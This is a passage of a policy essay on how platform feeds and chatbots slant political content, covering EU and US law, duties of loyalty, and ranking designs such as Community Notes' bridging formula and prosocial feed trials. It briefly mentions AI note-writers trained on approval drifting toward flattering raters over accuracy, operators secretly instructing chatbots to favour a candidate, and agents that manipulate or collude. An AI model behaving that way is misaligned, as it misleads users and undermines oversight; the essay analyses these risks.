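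The AI Act leaves much of this field to the DSA. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), AI inside a designated platform or search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if the operator follows the DSA's risk rules, unless significant new risks appear. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation as one such risk. This assessment covers the model behind a chatbot, but the system prompt, the choice of sources and the finished product can all introduce a slant later.

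### Why American law protects ranking

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to limit what platforms could do to political posts. Florida prohibited large platforms from banning candidates or using ranking to change the visibility of posts by or about them. The fine for banning a candidate for statewide office was $250,000 a day. Texas prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws.

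In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered the full range of services that the laws covered. But a majority said that an operator makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The First Amendment therefore prevents a state from overriding those choices to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

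The majority did not decide whether the protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the operator's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it holds when an operator lets an AI tool decide what counts as objectionable. Actual feeds combine responses to users' behaviour with the operator's own choices. X predicts likes and replies, but its engineers choose how to weight them and its filters apply company rules.

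This reasoning could give the strongest protection to the conduct that worries critics most. An owner who deliberately promotes his own politics is plainly expressing a view, while an operator that maximises clicks regardless of content may not be. The owner's conflict of interest would then be harder to regulate than the operator's specification failure, even if users saw the same posts in both cases.

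Laws that require disclosure are more likely to survive a court challenge, but not certain to. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial information from businesses if the burden is not excessive. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would reveal opinions on disputed subjects. Courts are therefore more likely to uphold a rule that platforms name the buyer of an advert than a rule that they explain why they consider a post extremist.

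Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is another obstacle for injured users. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied. Judges disagree about whether this covers recommendations. In August 2024 one federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned that if ranking is the operator's own speech, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230 does not protect it. In February 2025 another appeals court reached the opposite result in a case about Facebook's ranking.

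A chatbot composes its own replies, so Section 230 probably protects its operator less than it protects the operator of a feed. Even so, a voter who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer would need a legal ground to sue. She would have to prove that she relied on the chatbot, show that any warning to check its answers didn't defeat her claim, and persuade a court to put a value on a lost vote. Citizens whose only harm is living in a more hostile political climate have no comparable claim.

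In 2024 California required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive AI-made election material, and separately banned people from distributing it. A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025, the first because it conflicted with Section 230 and the second because it restricted too much protected speech. More than half of the states have laws on election deepfakes, and those that only require labels on campaign adverts are more likely to survive. None of these laws would reveal a feed that ranked genuine posts to favour one candidate.

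### A duty of loyalty

Like platform operators, doctors and lawyers know more than the people they serve, and the law forbids them to exploit that advantage. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold large amounts of personal data. Jonathan Zittrain favoured this remedy for the "digital gerrymandering" he had imagined. In 2018 Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act, which would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, but Congress has not passed it.

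A duty of loyalty is well suited to hidden slant. If a user asks a chatbot to compare two candidates and the operator has secretly instructed it to favour one, the operator would breach that duty even if every sentence in the answer is true. Courts often require a fiduciary with a conflict of interest to prove that it acted fairly. Applying that rule to operators would help with non-verifiability, because users would no longer have to prove from outside what happened inside the system.

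Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the practices that a duty of loyalty to users would forbid. Balkin answers that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a new legal duty to users would take priority. Khan and Pozen also feared that the label would make a harmful business model look respectable and distract from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up.

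Even a well-drafted duty of loyalty to users would not address harm to other people. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether loyalty means following what users say they want or what their behavior suggests they want. A narrow duty not to secretly slant answers about elections would avoid most of that problem, though American operators could still challenge it as a restriction on speech.

### The government as an interested party

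A government that threatens an operator with a fine becomes another of the operator's principals and can influence its choices to serve the government's own interests. Politicians who supervise how platforms rank political content also have to win elections, so they may see their opponents' success as a risk to democracy.

Officials and politicians in both the EU and the United States have given grounds to suspect political motives behind platform regulation. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Musk about the risk of harmful content just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. At the October 2026 briefing on TikTok, Regnier said the Commission did not care who won elections, but added that it would of course prefer "a European party", according to Știrile ProTV's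 *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. One remark does not show that politics drives the case, although the Commission had a stake in whether Romania elected a critic of the country's Western alliances. In the United States, the politicians behind the Texas law said openly that they wanted to stop platforms from silencing conservatives.

The DSA's wording leaves room for such interests. TikTok is under investigation over political content that may have spread too widely, and Meta partly over a policy of showing less of it. Either practice could harm civic debate, but an operator that can be faulted for showing too much or too little will look for signs of what the regulator wants. Suppose a category of lawful posts earns an operator €1 million and carries a 2 per cent chance of a €100 million fine. Removing the posts saves the operator €1 million on average, so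 it may silence people without any official asking it to.

Defenders of the Act reply that it regulates how operators manage risks and does not prescribe a political balance. Its list of systemic risks includes harm to freedom of expression and media pluralism, so an operator cannot delete one side's posts and claim to have protected the election. The Commission must also disclose its case and hear the company before imposing a fine, and EU judges can overturn the decision. In *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, Dumitrescu quotes Regnier describing the aim as ensuring that no technology executive had intervened in an election out of personal preference.

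These safeguards work better against formal decisions than against informal pressure. A court can review a fine, but it may never hear about a phone call that led a company to lower a post's ranking. Political supervision can also lead to too little enforcement as well as too much. The DSA requires the national regulators who enforce it to be independent of their governments, yet it gives power over systemic risks to the Commission, a political body that also negotiates on trade and war. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, partly attributes slow enforcement to tensions with the United States over trade and Ukraine. Vergnolle also describes intense American pressure to reduce enforcement.

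An independent agency would reduce that conflict, though governments would still appoint its leaders and set its budget. Regulators also have less room for partisan judgment when they enforce narrow rules. They can check whether an advert names its buyer, whether researchers received the data they were entitled to, or whether a chatbot gave the correct polling date, without deciding which party deserved more attention. They have no comparable standard for judging the right mix of political posts.

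## Can feeds and chatbots be built to serve users and the public?

A regulator can order an operator to reduce a risk, but somebody still has to design a feed or chatbot that reduces it. Designers have tried changing what the ranking measures, handing control to users or outside companies, and giving the public a say in the rules.

### Survey answers and quality scores

The least disruptive design keeps the ranking formula and adds terms to it. A *quality signal* is a score for a post that is the same for every user, for example from paid raters or a model that recognises clickbait. A *survey signal* is a user's predicted answer to a question such as "Is this post worth your time?"

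*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what platform staff knew about both, drawing on a one-day workshop and public or leaked documents. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey predictions.

Using these signals can reduce user activity at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years.

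Operators usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would probably have counted against YouTube's change. An operator can therefore harm both its users and itself by measuring a change's effects too soon. But these are only two cases, and people who keep using a service are not necessarily better off. Several platforms told the workshop that survey predictions were associated with users staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this association.

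Predictions of users' survey answers are also crude. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. They can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added "worth your time" predictions to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

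The choice of survey question determines whose interests count. "Is this post worth your time?" asks about the user, while "Is this post good for the world?", which Facebook also tried, asks about everyone. Random surveys are fairly hard to game because nobody can choose to receive one. Buttons for reporting or blocking posts are easier to game, and some people already use them to bury posts they oppose.

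### Rewarding agreement between opponents

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-documented use is Community Notes, the fact-checking system that X started in 2021. Volunteers write short corrections with sources, and other volunteers rate them. If a note scores highly enough, X shows it beneath the post to everyone.

Until 28 February 2022, X used a majority rule, under which at least 84 per cent of raters had to find a note helpful. Volunteers tended to approve notes from their own side and reject the other side's, so a large enough camp could publish what it liked. The new formula predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

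*r* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms. The constant *μ* reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *iᵤ* reflects how lenient a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *fᵤ* and the note's slant is *fₙ*, so their product is large when the two match. The helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint can explain is *iₙ*. X's software uses matrix factorisation to find the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. X publishes a note only if *iₙ* reaches about 0.40.

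Suppose that *μ* is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (*iᵤ* = 0), and that 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. Ignoring the penalty, two notes would score as follows:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Large camp: found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Small camp: found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Slant, *fₙ* | 0.5 | 0 |
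| Helpfulness, *iₙ* | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Majority rule | Published | Not published |
| Bridging rule | Not published | Published |

For note A, the large camp's average rating gives 0.3 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* = 1, and the small camp's gives 0.3 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* = 0. Adding them gives *iₙ* = 0.2. Another 900 supporters from the large camp would not raise that score, because the slant term already accounts for their approval. If nobody from the small camp rated the note, the ratings would determine only the sum of *iₙ* and *fₙ*, which would be 0.7. An equal penalty on both terms would split that sum evenly, so *iₙ* would be at most 0.35, which is still too low.

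The Community Notes software on X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X uses a single dimension of viewpoint. Both main camps could rate a note helpful even if it is one-sided in a dispute that cuts across them.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared several months before and after the rule change. Volunteers split less cleanly into two opposing groups afterwards, although negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent of all interactions. Ten independent evaluators also gave the later notes higher marks on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Other things on the platform changed at the same time, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

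### Are the notes fast enough?

The bridging rule leaves most notes unpublished. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.9 per cent of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 had the status that makes them public. Published notes also tend to arrive late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours after the misleading post. Another study, covered by Fortune (2025), found that notes took an average of 14 days to go live that year. A few very late notes probably pull that average up.

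Bertani and colleagues cite research in which half of a post's reposts happened within about six hours. If the number remaining keeps halving at that rate, about 82 per cent have happened by the fifteenth hour. A study cited by X's staff found that a published note cuts later reposts by 46 per cent. A note published at that point would therefore affect only the remaining 18 per cent, preventing about 8 per cent of all the reposts the post would have received. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* describes research that found public notes also changed what authors did with their misleading posts. The research compared posts whose notes just reached the cutoff for publication with posts whose notes just missed it.

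The delay matters most when news moves quickly. During the American hurricanes of 2024, only 10 per cent of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. At that pace, a rumour that began two days before an election would have done most of its spreading before a note appeared. ISD also warns that requiring consensus may leave the most controversial claims without a note, since raters are least likely to agree on them.

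Since September 2025, X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting outside developers connect AI systems that propose them. Human volunteers still rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a year later the number of notes published each day had risen by 86 per cent. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an independent test, also found that AI can write acceptable notes. Raters judged 1.12 per cent of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13 per cent of those written by people.

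Most of the AI notes come from X's own system, which uses versions of Grok and wrote 52 per cent of all published notes in June 2026. Volunteers can reject its notes, but the operator's model now has a large influence on which claims receive a correction. The company trained one version on past ratings to write notes that people will find helpful. Training on approval made some chatbots more flattering, and it could also favour notes that please raters over accurate ones.

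X still needs people to rate the notes. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports that the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. Researchers have not established that Grok caused the decline. Volunteers who stop writing may stop rating too. In an earlier analysis, Indicator found that having a first note published made a contributor 5 per cent more likely to write another.

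Community Notes is also vulnerable to coordinated raters. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on the system, found that a group could fake agreement between raters who usually disagree for up to about a tenth of lower-quality notes. X has since added safeguards against this. It also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds back some promising notes until more ratings arrive.

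### A trial of better-behaved feeds

The same idea can be used to order the feed itself. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Americans around the 2024 election. A browser extension altered each participant's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, much longer than the re-ranking experiment on X lasted. A control group kept the normal feeds.

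| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | 0.042 SD lower |
| Challenging stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defied party stereotypes | No clear change |
| Diverse approval | Swapped political posts for ones likely to interest both parties | No clear change |
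| Add news | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | 0.044 SD lower |

Taken together, the five rankings lowered polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they rated their own party lower. The trial found no effect on support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

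*Diverse approval* came closest to the principle behind Community Notes, but it had no clear effect on polarization. The two successful rankings instead moved hostile posts down or added news. The trial therefore gives better support to the claim that a feed can be made slightly less divisive than to the claim that approval from both sides is the best way to do it.

The commercial effect varied by platform. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, suggests that the rankings needed more testing with users, or that news about the other party is depressing to read. The *add news* ranking reduced polarization but worsened users' experiences by 0.068 standard deviations. The ranking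 that moved toxic posts lower in the feed reduced polarization almost as much, without a detectable loss to users.

These effects are small, and several conditions may have weakened them. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. As in the earlier trials, politicians and journalists had no reason to adapt their posts to the new ranking. If a whole platform adopted such a ranking, they might write more constructively, or they might phrase the same attacks in language that the software scores as compassionate.

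### Feeds that users choose or write

An operator can let users choose what they want instead of guessing, but few users change the settings. Most of the platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that only a few per cent of users used the ranking controls. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72 per cent did so if they had to turn the option on, but 35 per cent left it on if it was the default. The operator's choice of default therefore matters more than the number of settings it offers.

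With *middleware*, an independent company or charity would rank or filter a platform's posts in place of the operator, and each user would pick a provider. A voter could choose a feed from a newspaper, a church or a fact-checking group without leaving the platform her friends use. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, argue that such services should owe their users duties of care and loyalty. The operator would lose control over the ranking and perhaps some advertising revenue. A provider could abuse its position, for instance by taking money from a campaign while promising neutrality.

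Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, already lets outsiders build feeds. Users can choose from tens of thousands of them, some with tens of thousands of followers. People can also describe a feed in their own words and have a language model build it, although they often leave out important details. For example, someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm they want.

The 400-person trial in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested whether an interview could draw out details of the feed people want. Participants first wrote a description of their preferred feed. Some then answered an AI interviewer's questions about it, while others revised the description on their own. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, and 29 per cent preferred the earlier one. Those who worked alone were about evenly split.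 Participants judged whether a feed suited them, so the result does not show whether it informed them better or made them less hostile.

Users can hold a provider to its promises only if they can tell what its ranking is supposed to do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people feeds of political posts ordered by one of 25 hidden rules. Participants then guessed which of two new posts the same rule would rank higher. Their guesses were accurate, even for complex AI rankings, when the rule followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would have. When a rule failed any of these conditions, they did little better than chance. A provider that promised "calm discussion" might therefore be easier to check than one that ranked posts by combining sixty predictions, although users would still not see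 the posts it left out.

### Would a loyal agent serve anyone else?

An AI agent could read several platforms for its user and bring back what she wants. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish *platform agents*, which operators control and design to serve their own interests, from *agent advocates*, which act only for their users. An agent advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine her feeds, block tracking and make it easier to switch services.

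Advocates would need capable AI models that no platform controls, enough affordable computing power, and common technical standards. Regulators would also have to stop platforms from blocking the advocates. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that certify an agent's loyalty, and clearing houses that watch for agents that manipulate or collude with one another.

Their paper presents an argument without testing a working system. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that companies selling advocates would face the same pressure to make a profit as platforms, and that many earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. They still consider advocates an improvement on platform agents, because users would gain some bargaining power.

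That may be true only for users. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, the posts that Twitter users most wanted still included about as many attacks on their opponents. An advocate that followed the same preferences would select such attacks on every platform its user visited. Reisman and Whitt answer that agents should serve communities as well as individuals, and that a wider balance would emerge as agents negotiate with one another. But people without an agent would have no say in those negotiations, and two hostile communities might simply agree to ignore each other.

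The interests of users and the public conflict less in some tasks. A voter who asks for a polling date wants the right answer, and the public wants her to get it. If she asks for a comparison of two candidates, an agent loyal to her would at least have no reason to hide facts that hurt the candidate its maker prefers. A loyal agent ranking her feed could break ties in favour of less hostile posts, as in Milli and colleagues' variant, but only if that setting were the default or she chose it.

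### Letting the public set the rules

People who don't use an AI system have a say in it only if someone consults them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies decisions in an AI system's development that the public could take part in, including whether to build it, which data to use, who labels the data and what goal to train for. The paper counts everyone affected as a stakeholder, including people who never use the system. The neutrality tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 use the companies' own definitions of balance. A citizens' panel could set those definitions instead.

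Any such panel needs a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose five members are asked what percentage of a default feed should be political posts, and they answer 10, 10, 20, 30 and 80. The average is 30 and the median (the middle answer) is 20. If the last member exaggerates and says 100, the average rises to 34 but the median stays at 20. If each member wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number, nobody can gain by lying under the median rule.

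The median, however, can ignore a large minority. If 51 of 100 members want no political posts and 49 want 40 per cent of posts to be political, the median is zero, while the average is nearly 20 per cent. A panel must therefore choose between a rule that resists exaggeration and one that gives the minority some weight. When a panel decides several settings at once, the circular majorities that Condorcet described can return. Bachmann and colleagues use voting theory to compare such rules, but they do not recommend one or test one on a real system.

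The Collective Intelligence Project has run "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about how AI should behave. The *Democracy Levels* framework grades such efforts by how much power people actually have, from minimal consultation to real control. The grading is useful because an operator can hold an assembly and still keep control by picking the members, wording the questions or ignoring the answers. Most members will not be experts, so they would do better to choose among rules whose effects they can predict than to set dozens of weights in a formula.

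### Which designs do operators keep?

Operators have most readily adopted designs that keep people using the service or save money. Quality scores and surveys can keep people using the service, and they also help to satisfy advertisers and regulators. Chronological feeds reduce use. In the 2020 trials, users of a chronological feed spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. A group that Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit all used chronological or other feeds before moving to ranking mainly by predicted engagement.

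Community Notes is the most widely copied of these designs. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems, and Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Volunteers are cheaper than professionals and leave a company less exposed to charges of bias. In 2019, about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Adding a note under a post also costs an operator less than changing the ranking that put the post in front of people. But according to Indicator, Meta and TikTok left out the public data that X provides, so outsiders cannot check their systems as Selvam and colleagues checked X's.

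Operators have less reason to open their feeds to middleware or agent advocates, because that could take away the control their advertising business depends on. Bluesky opened its feed as a small challenger trying to attract users from larger services. A bridging feed falls between these cases. X might profit from one if the extra 19 seconds a day proved real, whereas Facebook would probably lose users' time to its rivals. Teams at most platforms work towards targets for the next six to twelve months. A manager who proposed a calmer feed would have to defend any early loss of activity against those targets, and the usual measures would not record the benefit to people who don't use the service.
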